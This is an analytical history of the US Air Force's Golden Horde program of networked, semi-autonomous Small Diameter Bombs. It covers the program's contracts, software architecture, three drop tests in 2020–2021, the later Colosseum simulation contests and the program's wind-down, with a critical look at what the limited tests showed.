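# Golden Horde: the US Air Force program for bombs that share data and choose targets together (2019–2021)

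## What Golden Horde was and how its bombs made decisions

Golden Horde was a US Air Force research program that modified small guided bombs so that, after release, they could exchange data by radio and divide targets among themselves in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran it through its Munitions Directorate at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A Pentagon contract notice named the program in March 2019, and the Air Force gave the first details that June. Test crews dropped twelve of the modified bombs in three tests between December 2020 and May 2021. AFRL then moved the work to simulation and small drones. AFRL calls such weapons "networked, collaborative and autonomous" (NCA), meaning that they coordinate their actions after launch without real-time human direction.

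The program started from the Small Diameter Bomb (SDB), a Boeing glide bomb of about 250 pounds, also known as the GBU-39. Satellite navigation (GPS) and an inertial unit, which tracks the bomb's own motion, steer it to a location set before release. The bomb entered service in 2005, according to *Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde Swarming Weapons* (Hitchens, 2021). One F-15E fighter can carry twenty of them. Each bomb follows its own instructions and flies to its original coordinates even if another bomb has already destroyed the target or something more important has turned up nearby.

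Cooperation was supposed to reduce that waste. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, told Hitchens that bombs able to share data could make up for others lost to air defenses, so fewer would be needed in each salvo. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal*, Brig. Gen. Anthony Genatempo, who then oversaw the Air Force's weapons purchasing, recalled the US strikes on Syria in April 2018, in which every missile had a fixed launch time, path and target. He suggested that if the missiles had been in contact, two that arrived four minutes early and destroyed a target could have freed the two behind them to go somewhere else.

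### From a new missile to an existing bomb

AFRL had first planned to put this kind of cooperation into a new weapon. In December 2017 it gave Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman contracts worth $110 million each for Gray Wolf, a low-cost cruise missile. Lockheed Martin's *Gray Wolf* (2017) described the missile as having "networked, collaborative behaviors". Defense Daily reported that the aim was a $100,000 missile that could attack air defenses in swarms.

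Several smaller projects ran alongside Golden Horde. Col. Garry Haase, who commanded the Munitions Directorate, listed them in AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*. One dealt with GPS receivers that resist jamming, and another with a seeker that homes in on the jammer. In a third, AFRL and the Navy combined a networked radio with a processor for cooperation software and had groups of ten uncrewed aircraft work together. The Pentagon calls such projects Joint Capability Technology Demonstrations.

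Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, then asked why AFRL could not demonstrate those pieces on a weapon the service was already buying. Haase told AFCEA that the first meeting was "a little painful" but that Roper was right, and that AFRL replaced a long serial development with a quick demonstration. Genatempo gave a different but compatible reason when he announced the change in June 2019: operational units were not asking for a new multipurpose missile. The War Zone's *USAF Wants To Network Its Precision Munitions Together Into A 'Golden Horde'* added a plausible third reason, that linking existing munitions carried less risk than inventing a new one. AFRL let the first phase of Gray Wolf finish, and *416th FLTS, AFRL tests "Gray Wolf" prototype cruise missile* (Casem, 2020) described a round of prototype tests in California a year later.

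Golden Horde then became one of the first three Vanguard programs, research efforts to which the Air Force gave extra money and priority so that they would move quickly into acquisition. The Air Force selected it in 2019, though some published accounts say 2020. An official caption from Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force announces Vanguard PEOs* gives 2019, and Albon (2019), in *Air Force identifies three 'vanguard' technologies*, reported that Gen. Arnold Bunch confirmed the three names on November 21. The 2020 date probably comes from a second announcement. According to AFRL's *AFTER A YEAR OF SUCCESSES, AIR FORCE CONTINUES TO ADVANCE S&T STRATEGY*, the Air Force announced the programs in November and assigned each one to an acquisition office the following February, with Golden Horde going to the office for weapons.

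Press reports usually value the program's contracts at $100 million for Scientific Applications & Research Associates (SARA), a California company, and $85 million for Georgia Tech's applied research corporation. These figures are maximums, because both contracts were "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity", meaning the government sets a limit and commits money only as it places orders. SARA won its contract in March 2019, and GovConWire put the first order at $15 million. Georgia Tech won its contract that December, with the first order capped at $46 million and $17.29 million committed at the time of award, according to the Pentagon notice in GCAC News' *Contract* (2019). The initial commitments therefore came to about $32 million out of a possible $185 million.

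Defense Daily reported that SARA's contract covered the bomb and Georgia Tech's covered a cooperating version of the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small Raytheon aircraft that confuses or jams air defenses. AFRL later dropped the decoy from the program, but Georgia Tech's engineers still had a large part in the bomb because it ran their software.

### Inside the modified bomb

AFRL called the result the Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb (CSDB). It had the outer shape of a laser-guided version of the SDB, whose bulbous nose holds a sensor that follows a laser spot on the target. Haase told AFCEA that the engineers emptied the nose and used the space for the parts from the earlier demonstrations.

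According to AFRL's report on the second drop (2021), SARA, the prime contractor, provided the seeker that homes on GPS jammers, and L3Harris provided the Banshee 2 radio. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) provided the radio's antenna, the processor and the cooperation algorithms, and Boeing integrated the new equipment into its bomb.

The seeker swap limited what the bomb could find on its own. Of the parts AFRL lists, only SARA's seeker senses the surroundings, and it detects GPS jammers. A CSDB had no camera for recognizing a launcher or a building. Planners had to load the position of any other target before takeoff, or someone had to send it by radio afterward.

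Haase traced the software's architecture to an earlier program called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. CODE was meant to let one operator command several drones, and to keep the drones working together if they lost contact with that operator. In a February 2019 demonstration in Arizona, six real drones and as many as fourteen simulated ones pursued their objectives without communications or GPS (DARPA, 2019). AFRL's adviser on autonomy, J.C. Ledé, said there that CODE used "play-based tactics", which let engineers easily write new tactics for each mission. The government owned the software, and the Navy was to take it over that year.

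It is less clear how much of CODE itself ended up in the bombs. Haase spoke of a third version of an architecture that began with CODE. GTRI, which wrote the bomb's algorithms, said in *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021) that the algorithms came from work on powered drones, but did not name the program. The play-based method is the part that can most safely be attributed to CODE.

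Moving from drones to bombs also required changes. A powered drone can hold its speed and height and circle while its software runs, but a glide bomb is always descending and loses range it can't regain each time it turns. Kyle Keppler, who led the algorithm work at GTRI, said his team had to limit both the bombs' flight paths and how often a bomb could change them.

### A decision, from planning to impact

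A mission planner made many of the decisions before takeoff, giving the bombs a list of known targets, a zone in which they were allowed to attack, and a set of priorities. Program manager Norma Taylor told Defense News (*US Air Force gears up for first flight test of Golden Horde*) that a weapon would have permission to change its assignment if a more important target appeared inside the zone.

AFRL called these constraints rules of engagement. The phrase ordinarily refers to a commander's orders about when troops may use force, which people read and interpret, but here it meant data loaded onto the bombs. According to AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2021), the rules defined what the weapons could and could not do, and what should happen if the software found no acceptable option.

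The rules came with a playbook, which is the collection of plays for one mission. A play is a group behavior, approved in advance, that the software switches on or off when set conditions are met. In Haase's example, a threat appears along the route, and two weapons leave the group to attack it while the rest continue to the main target.

After release, the bombs made radio contact and determined which bomb would go to which target. The software then monitored for changes, such as SARA's seeker detecting a jammer or a defender shooting down one of the bombs. The bombs could also receive an in-flight target update, a message from outside the group directing them to a new target.

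The software next compared the change with the loaded rules. In the first drop, as AFRL (2021) described it, the seekers detected a GPS jammer, but the rules ranked other targets above it, and the bombs turned to the two with the highest priority. If a change passed this check and met the conditions for a play, the play became active and the software worked out new assignments. To assign a glide bomb to a new location, GTRI's program had to confirm that the bomb had enough range left to get there. Some plays also controlled timing, such as a synchronized time-on-target attack, in which bombs adjust their flight paths to strike at a coordinated moment.

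Every bomb carried the same software, and none was in charge. Pete Crump, who led the autonomy work at GTRI, called the system "completely decentralized, so everybody kind of does everything". A defender therefore cannot stop the group by shooting down a leader. The bombs presumably need to hold much the same information, since processors working from different data could reach different assignments.

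Finally, the processor passed the new coordinates to the navigation system, which guided the bomb there as it would an ordinary SDB. If no coordinates arrived, the bomb flew to a fail-safe location chosen beforehand. This happened in the first drop, when the software picked targets but its output never reached the controls. The rules included a separate instruction for cases where the software worked but found nothing it was allowed to attack.

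AFRL explained how the bombs worked together by comparing them to an American football team. A coach calls a play in which every player knows his own role and everyone else's, and the team can switch to another play before the ball moves if the opponents line up unexpectedly. The bombs likewise had a limited set of plays, rehearsed in advance. AFRL likened the method to a quarterback calling a play, but a decentralized group has no quarterback. Football players can also improvise when a play collapses, whereas Scott (2021) reported that the Golden Horde system "only selects from set plays" and could not violate its rules. That limit is part of the design and depends on the software working as intended. A football team also changes its call before the play begins, while the bombs were to change theirs in flight.

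The limited repertoire is also why Haase objected to calling the bombs artificially intelligent. He told Defense News that they differed from a weapon that makes independent decisions using AI. The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* was looser, referring to systems driven by artificial intelligence. AFRL and GTRI described a set of prepared responses with conditions attached, plus a procedure for dividing up targets. AFRL used the label "semi-autonomous".

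Good plays proved hard to write. In September 2020, three months before the first drop, Brig. Gen. Heath Collins, Genatempo's successor, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force still needed to learn how the idea would apply to particular weapons and targets. He hoped competitions among companies, universities and military operators would help produce the playbooks.

### Three bombs and one target

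An example with invented numbers shows what cooperation could gain and what it would need. Three bombs are heading for target A and will arrive one after another. Each has a 0.8 chance of destroying it, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so A is destroyed with probability 0.992. But in 80 percent of cases, the first bomb destroys A and the other two are wasted.

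Now suppose that there are two lesser targets, B and C, within reach, and that a bomb has the same 0.8 chance against either.

| Plan for the three bombs | Chance that A is destroyed | Average number of targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| All three go to A | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| One each to A, B and C | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| All three start toward A, and any that A no longer needs go to B or C | 0.992 | 2.4 |

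In the last plan every bomb falls on a target that is still standing, so the average number of targets destroyed is 3 × 0.8. Spreading the bombs out would give the same average without radios, but would leave a one-in-five chance that A, the most important target, survives. Cooperation makes the destruction of A nearly certain without lowering the average total. It slightly reduces the average number of lesser targets destroyed, from 1.6 of the two when the bombs spread out to about 1.4.

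All of this depends on the later bombs having evidence that A has been destroyed, not just that the first bomb arrived. If they leave A as soon as the first bomb arrives, A survives one time in five and the result is the same as in the second row, so the radios provide no benefit. The first bomb is destroyed when it explodes, so something else has to observe the target to confirm that A was destroyed.

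The War Zone suggested in 2019 that weapons with imaging seekers could send back a picture of the damage so far just before impact. In the example, the second bomb's picture would show what the first had done. It would come too late to divert the second bomb, so it could free only the third, and the average would fall from 2.4 to about 1.6. The CSDB had no such seeker, so for most targets an aircraft, a drone or some other sensor would have had to supply the evidence.

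The later bombs would also need another target that the rules permit and enough height to glide to it. Genatempo's missiles had engines and were four minutes apart, but bombs from a single aircraft may land much closer together. A bomb can reach fewer places as it nears the ground.

If all three bombs strike A at the same moment, none can learn that another has destroyed it in time to divert. A is still destroyed with probability 0.992, but no bombs are left for B or C. A planner may accept this because defenders have less time to deal with weapons that arrive together, and overwhelming defenses was one of AFRL's stated aims. For any one target, though, the planner has to choose between striking all at once and keeping the later bombs free to go elsewhere. In May 2021, AFRL sent two bombs against a single location and had them arrive together.

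## What the three bomb drops showed

AFRL ran three CSDB drop tests in just over five months, each with more bombs and harder tasks than the last. Eglin Air Force Base's photo caption *Golden Horde* (2021) called the second test a "proof of concept", which fairly describes all three. All were at or near White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

| Date | Aircraft and bombs | New task | Reported result |
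|---|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2020 | One F-16, two bombs | Link up and choose targets in flight | Bombs chose targets but hit the fail-safe location |
| February 19, 2021 | One F-16, four bombs | Strike several targets at a coordinated time | Bombs struck the targets they had chosen |
| May 25, 2021 | Two F-16s, six bombs | Accept a new target from the ground; time two bombs against one target | Bombs struck all planned targets |

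### The first drop

The December date comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*. The squadron that flew the mission instead gave December 13 in a story, *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), and in a photo caption, *Golden Horde CSDB* (DVIDS, 2020). AFRL's date seems more likely because the 13th was a Sunday.

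After release, the two bombs made radio contact, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The loaded rules ranked the jammer below other targets, so the software skipped it and chose the two highest-priority targets. Defense News' *Air Force's Golden Horde swarming munitions program to get a second chance* (2021) reported that the bombs "sighted" those two targets. That probably overstates what they did, because the bombs could sense only jammers. Planners had entered the higher-priority targets before the flight, and the software most likely selected them from that list. If so, the test exercised the bombs' ability to rank targets more than to find them.

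The bombs then failed to act on their choice of targets. AFRL blamed "an improper weapon software load". Its commander, Brig. Gen. Heather Pringle, explained in February 2021 that the bombs' flight software could not accept an updated flight profile from the new processor, so they kept flying the original one. AFRL's announcement described the fault slightly differently, saying that commands were never sent to the navigation system. Either way, the problem was in the interface between the new equipment and the old bomb. The radios, seekers and target selection had all worked.

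The drop went fairly well as a test of the cooperation software but failed as a test of a weapon. Steven Stockbridge, the program's principal investigator, said he was "very pleased" with the result, while Air & Space Forces Magazine and Breaking Defense both led with the bombs missing their intended targets. Pringle said the test met nine of its 13 objectives, but AFRL's announcement did not list them, and a simple count would give a radio link the same weight as a hit on the right target.

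Unlike AFRL, Inside Defense reported that GPS jammers were the higher-priority targets. This was probably a misunderstanding, since AFRL's account is more detailed and Defense News also reported that the bombs prioritized other targets over the jammer.

Both bombs landed where planners had intended if anything went wrong, which could also count as a success for the fail-safe. Pringle's explanation suggests that this required no special safety mechanism. The fail-safe location was apparently just the end of the original flight profile, and the bombs flew there as ordinary SDBs would. This is reassuring about faults that cut the new processor off from the controls, but it provides no evidence about the more worrying fault, in which the processor sends wrong coordinates and the bomb follows them.

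### The second drop

Haase told Inside Defense that AFRL was fixing its software processes, which suggests that the error lay partly in how the team prepared and checked the bombs' software. GTRI had run extensive simulations before the flights, but these evidently did not reveal the bad software load. Before the second drop, the team corrected the software and tested it in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, where real weapon electronics run against a simulated flight. Such a test can show that two real components fail to communicate, if the engineers use the same software that will fly.

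Pringle said on February 4 that she expected two four-bomb flights that month. AFRL flew one, on February 19, and moved the last test to the spring. According to AFRL, the four bombs established communication, identified a "pop-up target", assigned themselves to multiple targets and struck them at a coordinated time. This was the most important result of the three tests because CSDBs had never before carried out assignments they had worked out in flight.

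AFRL did not explain what the pop-up target was or how the bombs learned of it. The term normally means a target that appears unexpectedly. If the test squadrons were right that the update sent in May was the program's first, the bombs can't have learned of the target from an outside message. Either their seekers detected it, in which case it was a GPS jammer, or engineers had scripted it into the software beforehand. A jammer seems more likely to me, but a scripted target would have tested how the bombs reassigned targets without testing whether they could sense a new one.

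The independent evidence for this test is a set of official photographs. The War Zone's *Golden Horde Swarming Munitions Program Back On Target After Second Round* noted four puffs of smoke and dirt close together, but cautioned that the outlet did not know the test's parameters or how well the whole test had gone. Mccurdy (2021) reported in *Air Force runs second swarming air munitions test over New Mexico* that the military had released little beyond the images and captions. AFRL published its own account the next day, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Weapon Swarming Project Fares Better in Second Test* noted that the Air Force still had not discussed the targets.

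The photographs confirm that four bombs landed near one another. This is consistent with a synchronized strike, but four ordinary SDBs aimed at neighboring points might leave a similar pattern. If the targets were that close together, the bombs may not have had to turn far to reach their new ones.

### The third drop

On May 25, two F-16s released their bombs at the same time, four from one aircraft and two from the other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) listed a larger radio network as the first of three objectives. The network now linked six bombs and a ground station.

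The second was an in-flight target update. While the bombs glided toward their initial targets, the ground station sent them the coordinates of a new, high-priority target. According to GTRI, the message went to the group, and the bombs determined which of them would take the new target. An operator can redirect a single weapon by radio without this kind of cooperation.

AFRL presented this as evidence that the bombs could connect to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and weapons across the services. The test showed only that six bombs could receive and act on a message from one ground station on a test range. A wartime network would also have to find the target and relay the message through several systems to the bombs before they had lost too much height.

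For the third objective, two bombs adjusted their flight paths to strike a single location together. Two others made a coordinated attack on two separate targets, as bombs had done in February. AFRL said that GTRI's timing algorithm handled the new arrangement without any software changes, which is a modest point in the algorithm's favor.

These descriptions account for four of the six bombs. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reported that the weapons struck each planned target, so the other two presumably hit what they were meant to, but none of the participants said what that was. It is also unclear whether the location that two bombs struck together was the new target sent from the ground, although GTRI called it "high-priority", which suggests it was.

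### Behaviors without a reported flight test

In June 2020, before the drops, program officials told Defense News that the bombs would switch to more important targets, accept new missions in flight, respond to threats and react to the destruction of other bombs in the group. The February and May tests covered the first two behaviors, at least in simple form. AFRL did not report testing the other two.

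The drops did not include threat avoidance, which is slightly surprising because Defense News had given it as an example of what the first, simple flights might involve. In that example, a group of bombs would meet a threat on the way to a target and change course around it. The December bombs detected a jammer, but they ranked it against other targets and never changed course.

AFRL also did not report removing a bomb from the group to see how the others would respond. Janes (2020) had reported that the Air Force wanted the weapons to re-form and reprioritize their targets if some were lost. GTRI said its decentralized design ensured that the mission could be completed after such losses. That is a reasonable expectation, since every bomb carries the software, but it is a claim about the design, not a reported test result. The surviving bombs would still have to notice the loss, agree on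 it and have enough range to reach the missing bomb's target.

The largest gap is that none of the accounts of the three drops includes a bomb changing targets because another bomb had already destroyed its original target. This was the idea behind Genatempo's Syria example. DSIAC's *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic "Golden Horde" on Adversaries* (2019), published by a Pentagon information center, described a similar scheme in which the surplus missiles would recommend new targets and a human would approve or reject them.

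The tests were also poorly suited to showing that a bomb could save munitions by diverting once another bomb had destroyed its target. Synchronized arrival leaves no time to divert, and AFRL made it a goal of both later drops. The CSDB also had no sensor for judging damage. In the earlier example of three bombs and one target, no flight evidence supports the plan that combines near-certain destruction of A with hits on B and C. The drops did show that bombs could change targets when given other reasons to.

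### The formation-flight claim

AFRL later wrote that the weapons had also managed to "fly in formation to negate counter-air threats" during the demonstrations (Sprague, 2021, *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*). This would be significant, because it implies that the bombs maneuvered as a group to get past defenses.

The accounts written closer to the tests do not support it. Neither AFRL's three test announcements nor the descriptions from Eglin and GTRI mention formation flight or report a test against air defenses. The closest match is a video the Air Force showed at a conference in February 2020, in which, according to Janes, CSDBs regroup in flight. The video can't be footage of a drop because it predates the first one by almost ten months.

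Without more detail, Sprague's claim is better treated as unconfirmed. Sprague may have known of something AFRL had left out of its earlier announcements, such as the bombs holding a formation for part of a glide. But those announcements were meant to list successes, so it would be odd for AFRL to omit one like that, and a test cannot show that a formation negates a threat unless it includes a threat. The statement in AFRL's fact sheet that the bombs could defeat targets "while resisting attrition" calls for the same caution, since no one reported a test in which a defender, real or simulated, tried to shoot them down.

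### How much three drops can establish

Nearly everything known about the results comes from organizations that ran the tests or built the equipment. Reporters added Pringle's explanation of the software fault and some useful skepticism, but they worked mostly from official statements and photographs. AFRL openly admitted the December failure, which makes its reports of success somewhat more credible, but it did not publish the measurements outsiders would need to check them.

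Miss distance is the most basic of these. "Struck" could mean a direct hit or an impact within some acceptable radius, and a late turn might make a glide bomb less accurate. GTRI said that two bombs arrived "nearly simultaneously" but did not give the interval. The difference between half a second and ten seconds would matter a great deal to a defender.

There were also very few trials. Cooperation is something a group does, so the twelve bombs count as three trials, and only two of the three groups carried out their choices. Even if both were trials of the same system under the same conditions, two successes can't rule out a quite unreliable weapon. A system that worked just 22 percent of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95 percent confidence that groups succeed at least 90 percent of the time, AFRL would have needed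 29 successful drops in a row, which would take 174 bombs at six per drop.

AFRL changed the number of bombs and the tasks in each trial, and Eglin reported that it also updated the software during the series. This is a sensible way to develop a prototype quickly. Because no trial was repeated, the series shows that each behavior is possible but not how often it would work.

The effect of jamming is also largely unknown. The December test included a GPS jammer, but AFRL did not say how powerful it was or whether it disturbed the bombs' navigation. None of the participants described an attempt to disrupt the separate radio link that the bombs need to cooperate. Nor did they describe a drop against working air defenses, although overwhelming such defenses was one of the program's main aims.

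AFRL reported no comparison with uncoordinated bombs. To measure the benefit of cooperation, AFRL would have had to drop ordinary SDBs on the same targets, or at least calculate their likely results, and compare the number of targets destroyed per bomb. Gunzinger's expectation that commanders could use smaller salvos therefore remained untested in flight.

Ten days after the last drop, Gen. Arnold Bunch, the head of Air Force Materiel Command, called the demonstrations a success but said the Air Force was still looking for "what gain" the system might offer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*. He wanted to investigate that in simulation first, using the drops as a technical baseline, because live tests require munitions, aircraft, ranges and many people.

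## The Colosseum tests and what became of the program

In March 2021, between the second and third drops, AFRL cut short its flights of modified weapons, cancelling a test of the cooperating decoy and a final test in which decoys and bombs would have worked together. The decoy had been due to fly from a B-52 bomber that summer, and the combined test was listed in published schedules for either fall 2021 or 2022. As a result, the program never flew two different kinds of weapon together to divide up a mission.

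AFRL kept the last bomb drop and moved the rest of the program to the Colosseum, a testbed where companies could compete using their own software and radios.

### Why AFRL changed course

The Air Force began rethinking the program before the failed drop of December 2020. In September, *AFA 2020* (Host, 2020) reported that the service was debating whether to put one capability on one weapon or to make cooperation a foundation of all its future weapons, according to Christopher Ristich, who directed its transformational capabilities office. Collins, the weapons acquisition chief, was already questioning whether the decoy belonged in the program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The 'Vanguard' of Change* (2020).

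The broader aim made the Small Diameter Bomb less important. When the Air Force Research Laboratory announced the result of the first drop in January 2021, it said "no intention currently exists" to field the technology on that bomb, and Haase said it was meant for other weapons. This was awkward for a program that had chosen an existing bomb so that it could move quickly. It also weakened the case for flying the decoy, since a second conversion would mostly have shown that engineers could fit similar equipment into another airframe.

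Pringle gave competition as the main reason for the new approach. In Breaking Defense's *AFRL's Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital 'Colosseum'*, she described a "government-owned reference architecture" in which more companies could offer their own versions of cooperating weapons. Such an architecture is a common set of rules for how the parts of a system connect. If the government owns it, a company can replace the software or the radio without permission from whoever built the rest. At a Mitchell Institute event in early February, she had said she wanted software that would be "more plug and play across weapons", according to Defense News' *US Air Force's 'Golden Horde' swarming munitions program to get second chance*.

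Pringle said in April that the Air Force also had unanswered questions about which radios would work best, how to build the algorithms and what sort of partnerships to form, according to Host's *USAF's Colosseum promotes competition among prospective Golden Horde technologies*. The bomb drops could not settle any of these questions because they had used one radio and one team's algorithms.

Defense News (2021) reported that Bunch cited the cost of live tests and wanted to hold them back until ideas had been refined virtually.

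Congress may also have had some influence. The Air Force requested $72.1 million for Golden Horde in fiscal 2021, more than for either of the other two Vanguards. Defense Daily's *Defense Authorizers Propose Reductions in Air Force Request for Golden Horde* reported that the defense policy committees proposed significant cuts. Aviation Week's *Senate Appropriators Promote 'Golden Horde' Swarming Munitions* reported that Senate appropriators were more favorable and proposed moving $36 million to a "tech transition program" to support the work. That is half the fiscal 2021 request, so the proposal probably concerned the same budget. Neither Pringle nor Bunch mentioned Congress as a reason, but the prospect of cuts would have been an incentive to give up the second weapon.

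### How the Colosseum worked

The Colosseum put cooperation software through increasingly realistic tests. AFRL's fact sheet lists software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and flights on surrogate drones, which are small reusable aircraft that stand in for a real munition and carry its software. The table adds a bomb drop for comparison.

| Test | What is real | What is simulated or replaced |
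|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The cooperation software | The weapons, their radios, the flight and the enemy |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some weapon electronics | The flight and the enemy |
| Surrogate drones | The software, its processor, radio links and flight | The munition; often some teammates and the enemy |
| Bomb drop | The whole weapon and its release | The enemy |

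The simulations were to use digital twins, virtual copies of particular weapons. Engineers correct the copy with data from the real weapon and then test changes on it. AFRL planned an early version for October 2020, modeled on technology from the abandoned Gray Wolf missile. Craig Ewing of AFRL described the plan in a September presentation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A software version of a cooperating weapon would fly a swarm mission and run into unexpected problems. The data would go through a cloud network to the digital twin, and machine learning would help engineers see where the weapon needed a different playbook or better software.

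A twin can only be as accurate as the data behind it. For the cooperating bomb, that meant data from only three drops.

AFRL hoped the arrangement would also attract companies that do not normally build weapons. A small software firm without bombs, fighters or a test range can still write an algorithm that runs in someone else's simulation. The bomb's own software could be one of several entries.

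The testbed took longer to build than the 2021 announcements might suggest. In 2022, an AFRL spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force positions autonomous drones, networked weapon systems as top priorities* that in the following year AFRL would set up and demonstrate a software integration and simulation laboratory, and demonstrate the hardware-in-the-loop stage at its Guided Weapons Evaluation Facility. The drones were due to fly before either was finished, so the competitors probably did not go through all the stages in the order the fact sheet implies.

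### Operation Protovision

AFRL announced the first contests, called Operation Protovision, on September 15, 2021. It ran them with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research center that does much of its work for the military.

DIU gave contracts to six companies, which Sprague called "gladiators": Autonodyne, EpiSci, L3Harris, Lockheed Martin, Shield AI, and Systems & Technology Research. GTRI and a team of AFRL engineers also took part. GTRI and L3Harris already knew the subject well, since GTRI had written the bombs' algorithms and L3Harris had supplied their radio. AFRL was both an organizer and a competitor. Its entry could provide a useful baseline for judging the companies, but its dual role is also a reason to want published scores.

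The Golden Horde Colosseum was modeled on AlphaDogfight, a 2020 DARPA contest in which AI programs fought simulated dogfights and the best one beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. The Johns Hopkins laboratory had built a virtual arena, also called the Colosseum, for that contest and drew on it for Golden Horde.

Contests were to take place every quarter, with the winners flying their software on drones in 2022. But Pringle said the same month that AFRL was still working out the schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *AFRL's Golden Horde 'Gladiator' Drones To Compete Virtually*. She expected each contest to build on the results of the last, and said AFRL meant to bring back live demonstrations at some point.

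Protovision was open to methods the bombs had not used. Pringle had said in April that the Air Force was looking beyond playbooks to more advanced AI, a shift that would affect human control as well as performance.

Scoring such a contest is harder than scoring a dogfight, in which one aircraft shoots down the other. In the earlier example of three bombs and one important target, A, bombs that spread out destroy an average of 2.4 targets, the same as bombs that cooperate. Sending every bomb to A destroys it with probability 0.992, again the same as cooperating. If judges used either measure alone, a team whose weapons never exchanged a message could score as well as one whose weapons cooperated. A sensible score has to combine several aims, and the ranking may then depend on how much weight each one gets.

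### The drone flights of 2022

AFRL's Networked Weapons Laboratory, a workshop in the Munitions Directorate that builds and flies small drones, flew the drones for the Colosseum demonstration in 2022. Kevin O'Neal, who led the directorate's autonomy, navigation and control branch, described the laboratory's three main types of drone in The War Zone's *How The Air Force Is Using Small Drones To Prove Big Capabilities*. The lightest was launched by hand and needed no runway. A larger one carried up to 45 pounds for two hours, and a jet-powered one carried 30 pounds at 300 miles per hour.

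O'Neal said that live drones flew the mission alongside "numerous simulated assets". In a setup like this, the software on a real drone can exchange messages with simulated weapons as though they were flying nearby, so a few aircraft can take part in a much larger attack. The laboratory kept the network that controlled the drones' safety separate from the software that made the group's decisions. This let operators watch over the aircraft while testing behaviors that engineers had not fully predicted.

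O'Neal did not say how many drones flew, what they had to do or how often they succeeded, so the demonstration is harder to assess than the bomb drops, for which AFRL at least listed objectives and admitted a failure.

The only published verdict came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), whose annual report for fiscal 2023 called EpiSci's software "best in class" in the Colosseum demonstration, according to Defense Daily's *EpiSci 'Best in Class' in Golden Horde Colosseum, DIU Says*. The web version of DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report* does not name EpiSci or give any scoring criteria. The ranking covered at most eight teams, and the best of them could still be well short of what a weapon needs. DIU had also chosen and paid the companies, so it had some interest in announcing a strong winner. I think the verdict is fair evidence that EpiSci did better than its rivals, but very little evidence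 of how well its software worked.

### What drones and simulations can test

The main advantage of simulation is that engineers can run many missions. If a group of weapons succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated missions, the statistical uncertainty in that 90 percent success rate is only about two percentage points either way, while three drops could hardly distinguish a good system from a poor one. Engineers can also run the same missions with the radios switched off, a comparison AFRL never reported from the drops. This is the most direct way to answer Bunch's question about "what gain" cooperation offers.

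However, running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the model. If the simulated radios work better near an enemy jammer than real ones would, even a million simulated missions will produce a very precise but wrong result.

Drones help with this because they use real radio links and processors in real flight. They also make it cheap to test what the bomb drops left out. A team can take a drone out of the group mid-flight to see whether the others detect the loss and reassign its target, then repeat the test the same day. O'Neal said the laboratory could try new hardware and software weekly or even daily, instead of making "a few very costly flights per year".

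Software that performs well on a powered drone may not do so on a glide bomb, because it may depend on turns that the bomb doesn't have the energy to make. The drones also let engineers test equipment before making it small enough for a munition, so a successful flight doesn't show that the equipment would fit in one.

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation could have revealed the software fault of December 2020, but a drone flight would not have, because a drone's navigation system is different from the bomb's. Only a bomb drop also tests release from a fighter and the accuracy of the impact. The methods work best together, but AFRL made most of its bomb drops before it had a simulation environment that it could have used to decide which drops were worth making.

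### Conflicting accounts of the ending

Officials gave several different answers about Golden Horde's future. In June 2021, Bunch said that, at least for the time being, it would not become a program of record, meaning an acquisition effort with its own approved place in the defense budget. He told reporters that parts of the technology might go into another weapon or system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His comments in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* left open the possibility that virtual experiments would lead to a program of record later.

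The outlook seemed much better by May 12, 2022, when Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, told a House subcommittee that Golden Horde and two other Vanguards would move into acquisition in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported this as a plan for all three to become programs of record.

By November 2022, Baldwin was describing Golden Horde as "coming to closure". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Golden Horde and Skyborg, a Vanguard that had built software for piloting drones, would close down and move into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing drones to fly with crewed fighters. Golden Horde would become part of a program of record instead of getting its own. Defense Daily also reported that the Air Force would end both efforts within a year and move their technology into other programs,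 including Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

Skyborg has an obvious fit with the new program, since both concern uncrewed aircraft, but Golden Horde's fit is much less obvious. Baldwin's quoted remarks about Golden Horde were mainly about weapons. She said the Colosseum would help engineers design future weapons with cooperation "designed-in from the start". Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, who directed plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, was more cautious that same month. He said that Golden Horde would remain a distinct effort, and that its lessons could inform the new aircraft but did not apply completely to drones, as The War Zone later recounted.

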